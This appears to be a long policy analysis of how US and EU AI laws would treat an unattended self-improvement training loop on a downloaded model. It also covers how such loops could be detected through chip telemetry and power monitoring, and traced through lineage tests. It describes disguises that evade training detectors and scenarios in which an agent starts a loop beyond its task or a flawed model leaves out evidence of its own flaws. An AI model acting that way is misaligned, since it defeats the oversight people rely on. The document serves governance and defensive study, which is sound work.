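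Under SB 53, the researcher's fine-tuned copy would be a frontier model, because the compute used in the original training run counts toward the copy's total. But the researcher would probably not be a frontier developer. The definition requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and the researcher has used a tiny fraction of that amount.

The wording leaves some room for the opposite reading. It refers to the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and these include the original training run, so one could argue that anyone who fine-tunes the model has "used" the compute behind it.

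On that reading, running a single cycle of the loop, which costs about $310, would make someone a frontier developer. Many universities have annual revenue above $500 million, and SB 53's definitions do not exempt them, so a university that employs the researcher could become a *large* frontier developer. It would then have to publish a risk framework and could be fined up to $1 million per violation. A court would probably reject this reading, because the legislature wrote in the law's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

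The RAISE Act has the same definition and a further ambiguity. Its $1,000-a-day penalty applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without the required disclosure statement, but the Act doesn't define "large frontier model". The penalty presumably applies only to large frontier developers, since only they have to file the statement. A New York start-up that runs a copy of a very large Chinese model might still want the regulator to confirm that it is exempt.

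Moonshot's position would change much more, because it would be a frontier developer and publishing weights counts as deployment. It would have to publish a report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. If its revenue exceeded $500 million, it would also need a framework. New York's law also covers frontier models that only operate in the state, so one researcher running a copy in Manhattan might bring the model within its scope, but collecting a penalty from a company in Beijing would be much harder.

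No one would have to report on the modified copy. Moonshot's report would describe the model as released, before the loop changed it. If the researcher put the improved weights online, they would not have to publish a report, because only frontier developers must do so for substantially modified models.

This matters more when the operator has more money. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and an American start-up spends about $42 million on another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so it is a frontier model under SB 53. But neither company has used 10²⁶ operations itself, so on the natural reading neither is a frontier developer. In the EU, the start-up would become a provider with systemic-risk duties if it sold the model there, because it used 37.5% as much compute as the original training.

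The table shows the results for the researcher's loop and for Moonshot. It includes SB 1047, the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

| Law or bill | Researcher, K2.5 | Moonshot, K2.5 | Researcher, original of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Moonshot, original of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No duties | No duties | No duties, on the natural reading | Release and incident reports; a framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
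| RAISE Act, from 2027 | No duties | No duties | No duties, on the natural reading | As in California, if the model is deployed or operating in New York |
| EU AI Act | No duties | Copyright policy and data summary, if the licence qualifies | No duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No duties | No duties | No duties | Safety protocol, testing and annual audits |

### Whether the original compute should count

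These laws differ on whether the compute used to train a downloaded model counts toward the total of a person who builds on it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count all the compute they use themselves on a project, including for failed branches and data creation, but not the compute behind open resources that others provide for free.

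One approach leaves out the compute used to train the original model, for two reasons. It is often impossible to find out how much compute went into an open model, and anyone can already download the model and start from it without effort. On this approach, the researcher's total would be about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP plus evaluations and failed runs, whatever the size of the original. The American start-up's total would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10²⁶.

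A company could leave most of the compute out of its count by publishing a half-finished model and downloading it again. Casper and his co-authors therefore suggest that regulators might include the compute used for any model that the same developer released openly in, for example, the previous six months. They treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so two partners could not avoid the count by splitting the work. But two companies with no contract, such as the American start-up and the Chinese company, still could.

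Casper and colleagues also take a stricter view of distillation than the EU does. The EU guidelines leave out the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model, even when the same company trained both models. Under the accounting principles, a company that trains a teacher model as part of a project has to count that compute. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of less than $6 million left out the cost of training the model it learned from.

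There is a strong case for leaving out open resources if the purpose is to find companies with large resources, because anyone with an internet connection can download an open model. The case is weaker if the purpose is to find dangerous models, since Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of further training can substantially change what a very capable model can do. They leave open how the law should treat someone who builds on an open model already above the threshold, but point to SB 1047 as one possible approach.

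As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had a separate, lower threshold for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model would have counted as a new covered model if the original was covered and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For an original trained with 10²⁶ operations, this compute threshold is close to the EU's one third. For larger originals, the EU test is looser. Someone could add 3 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times SB 1047's threshold, to a model trained with 10²⁷ operations without becoming a provider in the EU.

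K2.5 was too small to be a covered model, so the researcher could have run the loop freely. If the researcher had used the larger original, the loop's compute would have been about 1/6,700 of the fine-tuning threshold.

SB 1047 dealt with cheap fine-tuning mainly by placing duties on the original developer. Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to write a protocol explaining how it would test for the risks of later modifications. The protocol would also have had to address the possibility that someone could use the model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause critical harm. This second requirement comes closer to autonomous successor training than any framework topic listed in SB 53.

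The legislature weakened this part of the bill before passing it. Under a June 2024 version, described in the same Assembly committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), every copy with less fine-tuning than the threshold was a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer had to consider the risks of such copies. The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the researcher's $6,200 copy would have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative, though the developer still had to consider modifications in general when testing the original.

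It makes sense to hold the original developer responsible, since it alone decides whether to publish the weights, but it can't supervise what thousands of strangers do with them afterwards. The committee noted that the bill required a shutdown capability only for models that developers control, so a downloaded copy would not have one. And if the developer is in Beijing, a California law may have little influence over its decision to publish.

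### The same loop under an activity-based rule

The simple ban forbids anyone to run such a loop unless a person approves each training run. The researcher would comply if a person approved each run, regardless of K2.5's country of origin, its training compute or the university's revenue.

**A person approves each run.** The researcher reads the agent's plan before each cycle and decides whether to go ahead. This is lawful and adds little time or expense at this scale. If each decision takes half an hour and the researcher is available 16 hours a day, the loop completes about five cycles a day and finishes in just under four days, compared with just under three if it ran unattended. The idle chips add roughly $2,400 in cost. The relative delay would be greater for a much faster loop, because the half hour would be a larger part of each cycle.

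**A person reads summaries.** The agent runs day and night and sends a report each morning. It completes about seven cycles between reports, so if the researcher spots a mistake in the third, four more models may already have inherited it. The simple ban forbids this because nobody approved the runs. The "middle" draft from the previous section also forbids it, because a person who can explain the changes must approve each new model before it takes over.

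The researcher could try to comply by having the agent announce each takeover and wait ten minutes for an objection. Drafters should address whether silence counts as approval, since that would depend on the statute. They should also consider who writes the summary. In this loop the agent does, so a flawed model could leave out evidence of its own flaws without anyone instructing it to.

This version matters most to universities. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, nearly all the published work used automatic evaluation, with a person auditing the outcomes. A rule that requires approval before each run could force many academic groups to change how they work, while one that accepts regular audits would affect few of them.

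If the researcher starts the training loop on Friday and collects the final model on Monday, with nobody checking it in between, both drafts forbid the run. This holds even if the model has improved only at writing spreadsheet formulas. Detecting such a run is a separate problem.

A small change to the software can also alter the result. Suppose the agent runs on a closed American model throughout, and K2.5 is only the model it trains. No successor takes over the agent's job, so the middle draft allows the loop even if nobody checks it. The simple ban still forbids it if "successor" includes any new model that the agent trains to replace K2.5. The loop may also work better this way, because the closed model is probably better at research than K2.5.

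Neither draft covers Moonshot's part in the case, because Moonshot published the weights and someone else ran the loop. A legislature could also forbid people to supply models for unlawful loops, but a supplier who publishes weights for any purpose would rarely know about a particular loop. An American ban also wouldn't easily prevent Moonshot from running unattended loops in Beijing and publishing the resulting model. Unless the ban also covered the products of such loops, an American could lawfully download a model that would have been illegal to make in the United States.

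The bills before Congress and California's legislature differ just as much on this case. Becker's limits on pace would not affect the researcher, since they cover only about five large developers. The Sanders and Casar bill might apply even before the loop begins, because it forbids anyone to possess a system that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If K2.5 met that description, downloading it could be an offence, and the researcher could not use their approval of every run as a defence.

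### How far behind the downloaded model is

Developer-based laws leave out the researcher, and how much that matters depends on how good the downloaded model is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, longer than Raschka's overall figure of three months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

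Neither figure measures skill at AI research. If the lag in that skill is similar, it is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. Claude's share of leading work at Anthropic rose from about 1% to 26% in the six months to August 2026. A comparable open-weight model would have been available by November with a three-month lag, or would arrive in March 2027 with a seven-month lag. This comparison is rough, since Claude's share also depends on Anthropic's internal tools and how its staff use them.

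A developer-based law is therefore the main control on a new capability for perhaps three to seven months, until people the law doesn't cover can download something similar. With a lag this short, legislators would have to write a wider law before seeing what the leading models do, whereas a lag of several years would give them time to watch first.

A compute threshold may also exempt the makers of these models. If K3 and K3.1 Pro each took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a model three months behind the leaders used roughly a tenth of the compute set by the American threshold. Moonshot would then have no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even if it were based in San Francisco.

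The lag could shorten further if California made the largest companies wait before using new models to train other models, because Moonshot could use the time to catch up. The effect would be smaller if Chinese companies depend heavily on distilling the leading American models, because the delay would also leave them less to learn from.

The researcher trails the leading companies by more than the model's three-month lag. The researcher has 48 chips for a weekend, while a large company can run thousands of experiments of this size at once and has specialists to interpret them. For dangers that come from very large-scale research, leaving out one academic is a minor flaw. It is a more serious flaw for dangers that a single capable model can create, such as cyberattacks, although the longer lag there gives slightly more time.

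American companies that build on Chinese models are a greater concern than the academic. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that both start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Such a company could afford a loop hundreds of times larger than the researcher's, but however high its revenue, it would not be a frontier developer under SB 53 unless it also trained a model above the threshold.

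The chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule would depend on where a model came from, regardless of the developer's size or the user's conduct. On a federal contract, the researcher could not use K2.5 even if they approved every run, but could leave the same loop unattended on Amazon's Ergo.

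## How would a prohibited training loop be detected?

A regulator would almost certainly notice a training run at the frontier, but would probably learn of a small loop only if somebody reported it or the operator published the result. Instruments can detect that chips are training a model, but not whether a person approved the training, which under many activity-based rules determines whether the loop is legal. Evidence of approval has to come from logs, auditors and staff, which a large company has in abundance but a lone researcher almost entirely lacks.

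### 30,000 chips or one server

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 96 days on about 30,000 chips. The researcher's loop on K2.5, at 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, takes 65 hours on 48 chips. It might also run on a single eight-chip server in about 16 days. Eight of the newest chips have enough memory for the largest open-weight models, which take up around a terabyte, but the researcher would have to use a light form of fine-tuning that updates only a small part of the model.

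Electricity use differs just as much. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes that a chip and its share of the overhead draw up to 1.1 kilowatts.

| | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | The researcher's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30,000 | 8 |
| Time | 96 days | 16 days |
| Total use | 2.9 million chip-days | 130 chip-days |
| Peak power | 33 megawatts | 9 kilowatts |

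The large run needs as much power as a small town, so the electricity supplier, the chip seller and hundreds of employees know that the site exists. The loop needs about as much power as a home charger for an electric car.

### Reports and auditors inside large companies

White explains that Becker's bill, SB 27, would require the largest developers to publish monthly reports on their models and computing power, and that independent evaluators would verify the reports. According to Data Governance Signal, the reports would show how much of a company's computing power goes to reducing risks, to research and development, and to serving customers.

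These totals would show whether a company had moved a large share of its chips into research, but not how much of that research ran without people, since work by a closed loop and work by engineers both count as research and development. To enforce the bill's cap on self-improvement, the state would need a separate figure for it, and someone would have to decide which computing jobs to include. A model writing training text for its successor, for example, uses chips in much the same way as a model answering customers. Small loops would also go unnoticed in the totals, since eight chips out of a million is 0.0008%.

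The evaluators would depend on the company's own records of what each job was for. They would also have to be paid, and Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided, according to The San Francisco Focal.

California's current law, SB 53, has no such check. A central complaint in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, is that the law provides no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the sponsors dropped this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly. Illinois has since passed the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models, the consultancy ML Strategies reports.

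A yearly audit can examine a training loop only after it has run, and a fast loop might go through hundreds of generations between audits. Khanna's bill and California's AB 1 would instead place auditors inside frontier companies. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that AB 1 would also extend the state's rules to model development.

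An auditor inside the company can check what its AI systems are actually permitted to do, read the approval logs and ask the people named in them what they approved. No other official source gives such direct evidence of whether people are making the decisions.

There may be far more activity than a few auditors can follow. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, describing the stage of automation that the company is "pushing toward". At that stage the loop is fully closed, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands run while people "monitor by exception". Auditors would have to sample the logs or use their own AI systems to read them.

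A comprehension audit samples pieces of work and tests whether the people responsible can explain them. Bodkin and colleagues define the unit of work by its purpose and effect, so hundreds of agent runs can form a single "contribution". Whoever directed the work and accepted its results must answer for all of it. An auditor could therefore treat a thousand cycles of a training loop as one contribution. If nobody could explain how the final model came about, that would be good evidence that nobody had supervised the cycles. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release models and have to withdraw affected releases.

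Auditors can only choose among projects they know about. A failed audit also doesn't prove that a loop ran without approval, because people can approve work they don't understand. Under a rule that requires only approval, a team that did this would fail the audit but still obey the law.

The company itself may not know about the loop, for instance if an agent set it up over a weekend without being told to. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues that would help, called "oversight red-teaming". The company tells an AI system to subvert the company's research process, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its monitoring catches the system. It could run the same test with an unauthorised training loop.

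None of these measures would cover the researcher or the two-person laboratory. The bills would send auditors only to frontier companies, and far too many people rent servers for a regulator to place an inspector with each of them.

### Whistleblowers

Even when the logs look perfect, an employee may know that nobody reads the plans before clicking "approve". Employees already describe such habits in public. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

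SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report risks or violations. According to a 2025 bill analysis for the California Legislature, they may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The developer may not forbid such reports by contract or retaliate against employees who make them.

The analysis refers simply to employees, but SB 53 as enacted protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training software may well be best placed to notice an unattended loop and still fall outside that group. To be protected, the employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't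 forbid autonomous loops, so it wouldn't protect someone who reported a loop that only made research faster.

An activity-based ban would change this even if it had no whistleblower clause. California's general employment law already protects employees who report violations of the law to the authorities, regardless of their job or their employer's size. If state or federal law prohibited the unattended loop, the engineer could rely on that protection.

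Whistleblowing works best in large organisations, because a secret is hard to keep when hundreds of people share it, and the company can't easily tell which of them reported it. In a two-person laboratory, both people may be guilty, and if one reported the other, it would be obvious who had done it. A university falls in between, since students and system administrators may notice a server that trains models day and night but would have no reason to think this unusual.

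### What a data centre can see

A company that rents out chips knows which customers are using them, how many they use and for how long. A run on 30,000 chips would be among its largest orders. Renting chips for the researcher's loop would cost only about $6,200, and a university that owns its servers could run the loop without renting any.

Data centres could also keep a register of the work that runs on their chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "compute accounting". To check an entry, inspectors would repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and see whether it produces the declared result. The aim is to account for enough chip-hours that the remainder would be too few for a large training run.

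This works much less well for small loops. If inspectors account for 99.9% of what 30,000 chips do in 96 days, the remaining 0.1% comes to about 2,900 chip-days. That is far too little for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but enough for 22 loops like the researcher's. Another proposal in the same paper is to divide chips into small groups whose links to the outside are too slow for the groups to train a model together, but the researcher needs only one group.

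A data centre can also use measurements to classify what its chips are doing. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a model, and therefore roughly three times as much energy. Training also repeats a cycle of phases that ends with an update to the parameters, and this cycle creates a regular pattern in the power supply.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that tells training from all other work using nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. The readings contain nothing about the customer's data or model, so a data centre could collect them without looking at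 trade secrets.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The disguises in the last round relied on detailed knowledge of the classifier, which a real operator would rarely have. The improved classifier caught 43% to 87% of training under new disguises of this kind, and at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several chips.

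Software under the operator's control normally reports these readings, so a regulator could trust them only if tamper-resistant hardware protected them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It detected at least 99% of training under three of four disguises, even when its training data did not include the disguise. It detected 48% to 88% under the fourth, and at least 98% once they added a rule aimed at the parameter update. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. But somebody would have to install and guard a probe on every chip, and they tested only one chip.

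Kimpson and colleagues studied a cheaper arrangement, a power meter for the whole building. In their simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. One of the eight disguises they tried could hide training in most five-minute periods, but the meter still caught at least 87% of those runs over a whole day. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

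| Study | What it measures | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip itself | 98.9% detected, 3.1% false alarms | 43% to 87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy across three kinds of work | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a simulated building | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | At least 87% over a day, 0.1% false alarms |

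These results are encouraging for a regulator who wants to know whether a data center is secretly training a large model, but they are much less helpful for detecting small loops. In the simulated data center, one large job uses 90% of the power, and several small training and fine-tuning runs continue in the background whether or not the large job is training. The meter is meant to filter out small runs like the researcher's.

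A monitor on the chips would detect the researcher's training, but fine-tuning is an ordinary reason to rent a server and wouldn't look suspicious. None of the three studies tried to distinguish an autonomous loop from training that a person supervises. The timing of the jobs might offer a weak hint. If someone approves every run, the server sits idle while that person sleeps, whereas an unattended loop keeps starting new runs overnight. But many people also queue ordinary jobs to run overnight.

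A fourth method, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), starts from what the operator declares. The monitor learns the electrical pattern of the declared work and raises an alarm when the chip does something else. It needs no examples of training, so nobody has to know in advance what forbidden work looks like. But even rare false alarms would add up at a large site. If each chip raised one every ten hours, 30,000 chips would produce 3,000 an hour. This approach suits a data centre that claims only to serve customers, but it would raise no alarm if the researcher truthfully declared "fine-tuning".

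### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when prohibited loops are rare. Suppose a group of data centres runs 100,000 jobs in a month, and 10 of them are prohibited loops. A detector that catches 95% of the loops and wrongly flags 1% of the other jobs would flag nine or ten loops and about 1,000 permitted jobs.

real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

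share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Investigators would have to check more than 100 alarms for every prohibited loop they found. If each alarm took one person a day to check, one month's alarms would keep four or five people busy for a year. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

The figures in the studies look better because the experiments included a lot of training. In Rahman and Tajdari's collection, 867 of the 1,404 runs were training, and about 97% of the classifier's alarms were correct. If a loop detector had that classifier's 3.1% false-alarm rate in the illustration, only about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct.

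The illustration is also optimistic because it assumes a detector that can recognise prohibited loops, while existing detectors only recognise training. If 20,000 of the 100,000 jobs were lawful fine-tuning, a perfect training detector would flag all 20,000 along with the 10 prohibited loops.

A second check would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 9 loops and 10 lawful jobs would fail both checks, which investigators could review in two or three weeks. In practice the mistakes would probably be related, since a lawful job that looks like an unattended loop on one measure is likely to look like one on another.

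Restricting the search to large jobs would help more. If only 200 of the jobs used more than 1,000 chips, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about two false alarms a month, and investigators could visit both sites. Developer-based rules have this advantage, as does any activity-based rule with a size limit. Under a ban on every unattended loop, investigators would need some other reason to look at a particular job, such as a tip.

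A data centre that rents out chips has reason to prefer fewer alarms, because each false one annoys a paying customer. Rahman and Tajdari point out that users of their classifier can adjust how readily it raises an alarm. A regulator could set it to catch nearly all training and accept more false alarms, while a provider would probably accept more missed training to get fewer false alarms. A law that relied on providers to report loops would therefore have to specify the setting, or at least require tests of what each provider's system misses.

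### Requests to closed models

A company that offers a model only through its own servers can see what users ask it to do. In June 2026, Anthropic announced limits on requests about developing frontier language models, such as help with building pretraining systems or designing AI chips (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

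Willison criticised the idea of a model silently giving worse answers, and soon added that Anthropic had "walked back" the policy after widespread outrage from researchers. He does not mention a replacement.

Anthropic designed the limits to hinder people and said nothing in the announcement about reporting them to anyone. But a provider has to recognise a request before it can weaken the answer, and it could use the same system to alert a regulator. This would work best when the agent running the loop uses the provider's closed model. The provider would then see the agent read the results, choose the next change and launch the next run, hour after hour, without a message from a person, which is better evidence of autonomy than any power meter reading.

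If the agent and the model in training are both downloaded copies of K2.5, neither the provider of a closed model nor Moonshot, K2.5's developer, could see the researcher's loop. If providers began to report loops, more operators would have a reason to use downloaded models, which by late 2026 were only a few months behind closed ones.

Giving companies this role also creates a conflict of interest, because a company that decides which AI research looks suspicious is often judging its competitors. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, complained that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while it hindered others. Howard argued that a laboratory that wants to slow self-improvement should bar itself from using its best model for such work and let everyone else have access. A law could reduce the conflict by defining what providers must report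 to a regulator, without giving them the power to weaken their models' answers.

### Published models and papers

Most people who build self-improvement loops today publish them. Chen and colleagues found 1,250 papers for their survey, and a paper normally explains how the loop works and where people take part. A regulator could learn from the methods section of the researcher's paper that nobody reviewed the 20 cycles. Checking published papers costs almost nothing and produces few false alarms.

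Companies also publish useful evidence, often because automation impresses investors. Willison reports that a video for Anthropic's stock offering in November 2026 describes how Mythos, one of the company's models, got Claude running on a new family of chips in three days with "basically no human intervention". OpenAI published a chart showing that its median researcher's daily spending on programming agents rose from nearly nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. A regulator could use these disclosures to decide where to send auditors, though neither proves that a closed loop exists.

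Papers can provide evidence of a prohibited loop, but they often appear months after the experiments, by which time the loop has finished and others may have copied the model. An operator can also release a model without explaining how it was trained, and the weights alone wouldn't show whether a person had approved each step.

People publish these loops because they are legal. After a ban, anyone who still ran one unattended would have a strong reason to leave that detail out of the paper or not to write one. The regulator would lose its easiest source of information about small loops just when it had a ban to enforce. A reporting duty without a ban would discourage publication less, and so would a ban that exempts small loops.

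### How long monitoring will remain possible

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments are gradually losing the ability to restrain AI development, whether or not they decide to use it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced training.

Training is much easier to monitor than use because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all advanced chips. A government that acted today could find most of the chips and have inspectors monitor what runs on them.

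Several trends would make detection harder. Smuggling and government stockpiles could put chips where inspectors can't reach them. Better ways to link distant clusters could let many small sites train one large model. Training is also becoming more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 30,000 chips for 96 days now, then two years from now an equally capable one would need about 3,300 chips for the same 96 days at the slow end of that range, and about eight at the fast end, as many as the researcher's server has.

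That range is too wide to show how much time governments have. Barnett accepts that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return is near, and concludes that governments should preserve the option early, while doing so is easy. Barnett rates some of the changes as reversible, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections, and others as almost impossible to undo, including progress in training methods and the release of a dangerous model.

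A released model that can automate AI research would be especially hard to contain. Its users could discover better training methods by running it, so inspectors would have to monitor the use of models as well as their training, even on very small clusters. A government could not solve this problem by deleting the model, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

By this reasoning, the opportunity to monitor loops like the researcher's has largely passed, because K2.5 is already public and the loop fits on one server. Governments may still be able to control what they fear most, the large-scale automated research that Barnett has in mind. That research is far larger than the researcher's 20 cycles and still seems to need many chips for experiments. Barnett also notes that comprehensive monitoring matters less to governments that accept less assurance, such as those that rely on legal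 liability or company reports. A legislature could forbid small loops, expect to catch few of them, and still deter universities and companies that have a reputation to lose.

A government that wanted to catch most small loops would need much more intrusive methods. Barnett suggests that states might have to track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work, partly because so few people can now advance the frontier. But if AI systems do the research, governments will learn much less from interviewing researchers.

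## How would a detected loop be traced to a model and a responsible person?

An investigator who finds a server that has trained models all weekend, or a published model of unclear origin, has to work out which model the weights descend from, who ran the loop and who is legally responsible. Lineage tests can usually identify the parent model if the investigator has a copy of the weights. Finding the person who ran the loop depends on ordinary records such as accounts and logs. That person's legal responsibility depends largely on what they knew, which is hardest to establish when an agent started the training without being told to.

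### Which model the weights came from

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's parameters only slightly, so the fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's structure. Models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with very different parameters, even if they behave alike. A lineage test measures how much structure two models share.

The most direct tests compare the models' weights. Comparing them number by number is easy to defeat, because someone can reorder a model's internal units and flip the signs of some parameters without changing what the model does. The test in *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first compares the numbers that each model uses to represent words, which reveals any reordering or sign changes. It then corrects for these changes and compares the parts of the two models that control how each word affects the others.

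The test correctly classified all 150 pairs of models it was tried on, including 60 in which one model descended from the other and 90 in which the models were unrelated. It still worked after further training on as many as 5.5 trillion tokens, 275 times as many as in the researcher's loop on K2.5. A comparison takes about 30 seconds on one graphics card. These results don't rule out false matches, though. A test that wrongly matched 3.3% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one in twenty chance of classifying all 90 correctly.

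Weights can also show roughly how heavily someone has trained a copy. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open-weight models using two measures. The first is based on the overall size of the weights in each layer, and fine-tuned models scored nearly 1 for similarity to their parent. The second is based on the directions in which the weights have shifted. On this measure, a Llama model scored 0.976 when the researchers fine-tuned it on 10% of a data set and 0.889 when they used all of it. One company's own reasoning version of a model, which had far more training, scored 0.184. But neither measure would show whether one training run or twenty produced the change, or whether a person approved the training.

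If a company offers a model only through a web service, an outsider can't see the weights and has to compare the model's behaviour with that of its suspected parent. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) does this with 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently gets wrong and to which an unrelated model rarely gives the same wrong answer. Sharing many of these mistakes therefore suggests that one model was derived from the other. In one example, a fine-tuned copy gave its parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10.

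In a test on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly matched 1% of unrelated ones. Four other methods detected at most 19.4% at the same rate of false matches, though the best reached 81.6% when every model received the questions in the same plain format. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method against anyone trying to evade it, and they acknowledge that someone who knew where the questions came from could train a model to answer them differently. They also warn against using a match as the only basis for enforcement.

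An investigator with no particular parent model in mind has to compare the suspect model with many candidates. Even with a 1% false-positive rate, comparing it with 500 unrelated open-weight models would produce about five false matches. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes most lineage tests for relying on rules of thumb with no statistical guarantee, which limits their reliability when the stakes are high.

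Tests that compare the internal activity of two models as they process the same text can wrongly link unrelated models. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured this similarity for seven unrelated models and got scores between 0.61 and 0.80. An earlier method treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated, so it would have linked every pair. One small Qwen model scored as more similar to a separately trained Qwen model (0.685) than to its own fine-tuned version (0.674). Models that learn similar tasks from similar data may come to represent text in similar ways. Tang and colleagues got better results by comparing how the activity changes from one layer to the next, so a court would need to know which kind of test an expert had used.

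A developer can also embed a fingerprint before releasing a model, for instance by training it to give a secret response to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can then check a suspected copy. According to Zeng and colleagues, these fingerprints can make the model worse and may not survive heavy further training. An American investigator could use one in K2.5 only if Moonshot had added it before release and shared the prompt.

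All these methods work best when the successor inherits its parent's weights. If a loop instead trains each new model from scratch on text the previous model wrote, comparing their weights should show no relationship.

### When descent matters

Under a developer-based rule, a model's descent can determine whether any duties apply. Under SB 53, for example, a large frontier developer can leave a new model out of its risk framework if it trained the model from scratch with little compute, but not if it fine-tuned an earlier frontier model. A lineage test could show whether the new model was derived from an earlier one.

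The EU's one-third test also depends on knowing the parent model. Knowing the parent would matter even more under the proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. A contractor could rename a fine-tuned Kimi model and call it American, and a lineage test might be the only way to prove it was derived from Kimi.

A model's lineage matters much less under an activity-based rule, which treats an unattended loop the same way whichever model it started from. Lineage tests could still help link pieces of evidence. If investigators find a saved copy of a model on a rented server, a close match with a model published later suggests that the two came from the same project. The match wouldn't show whether anyone approved the runs.

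If the law defined successors by their inherited parameters, the prosecution would have to prove in every case that one model descended from another. A lineage test with a 1% error rate would probably need support from other evidence.

### Linking the job to a person

To find out who ran the researcher's loop, an investigator would probably start with the company that rented out the 48 chips. Its records show which account ordered them, when the job ran, who paid, and which internet addresses people used to log in. The site that hosts K2.5 may have a record of the download. The history of the loop's code shows who wrote it, and emails or chat messages may show who knew about it.

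The agent's log is the most valuable record because it normally contains the first instruction, the agent's permissions and every later message from a person. An instruction such as "keep improving the model until Monday", followed by 65 hours without a human message, is strong evidence that someone deliberately left the loop unattended. If the instruction was only to fix a bug, the same gap is evidence that the agent went beyond its task.

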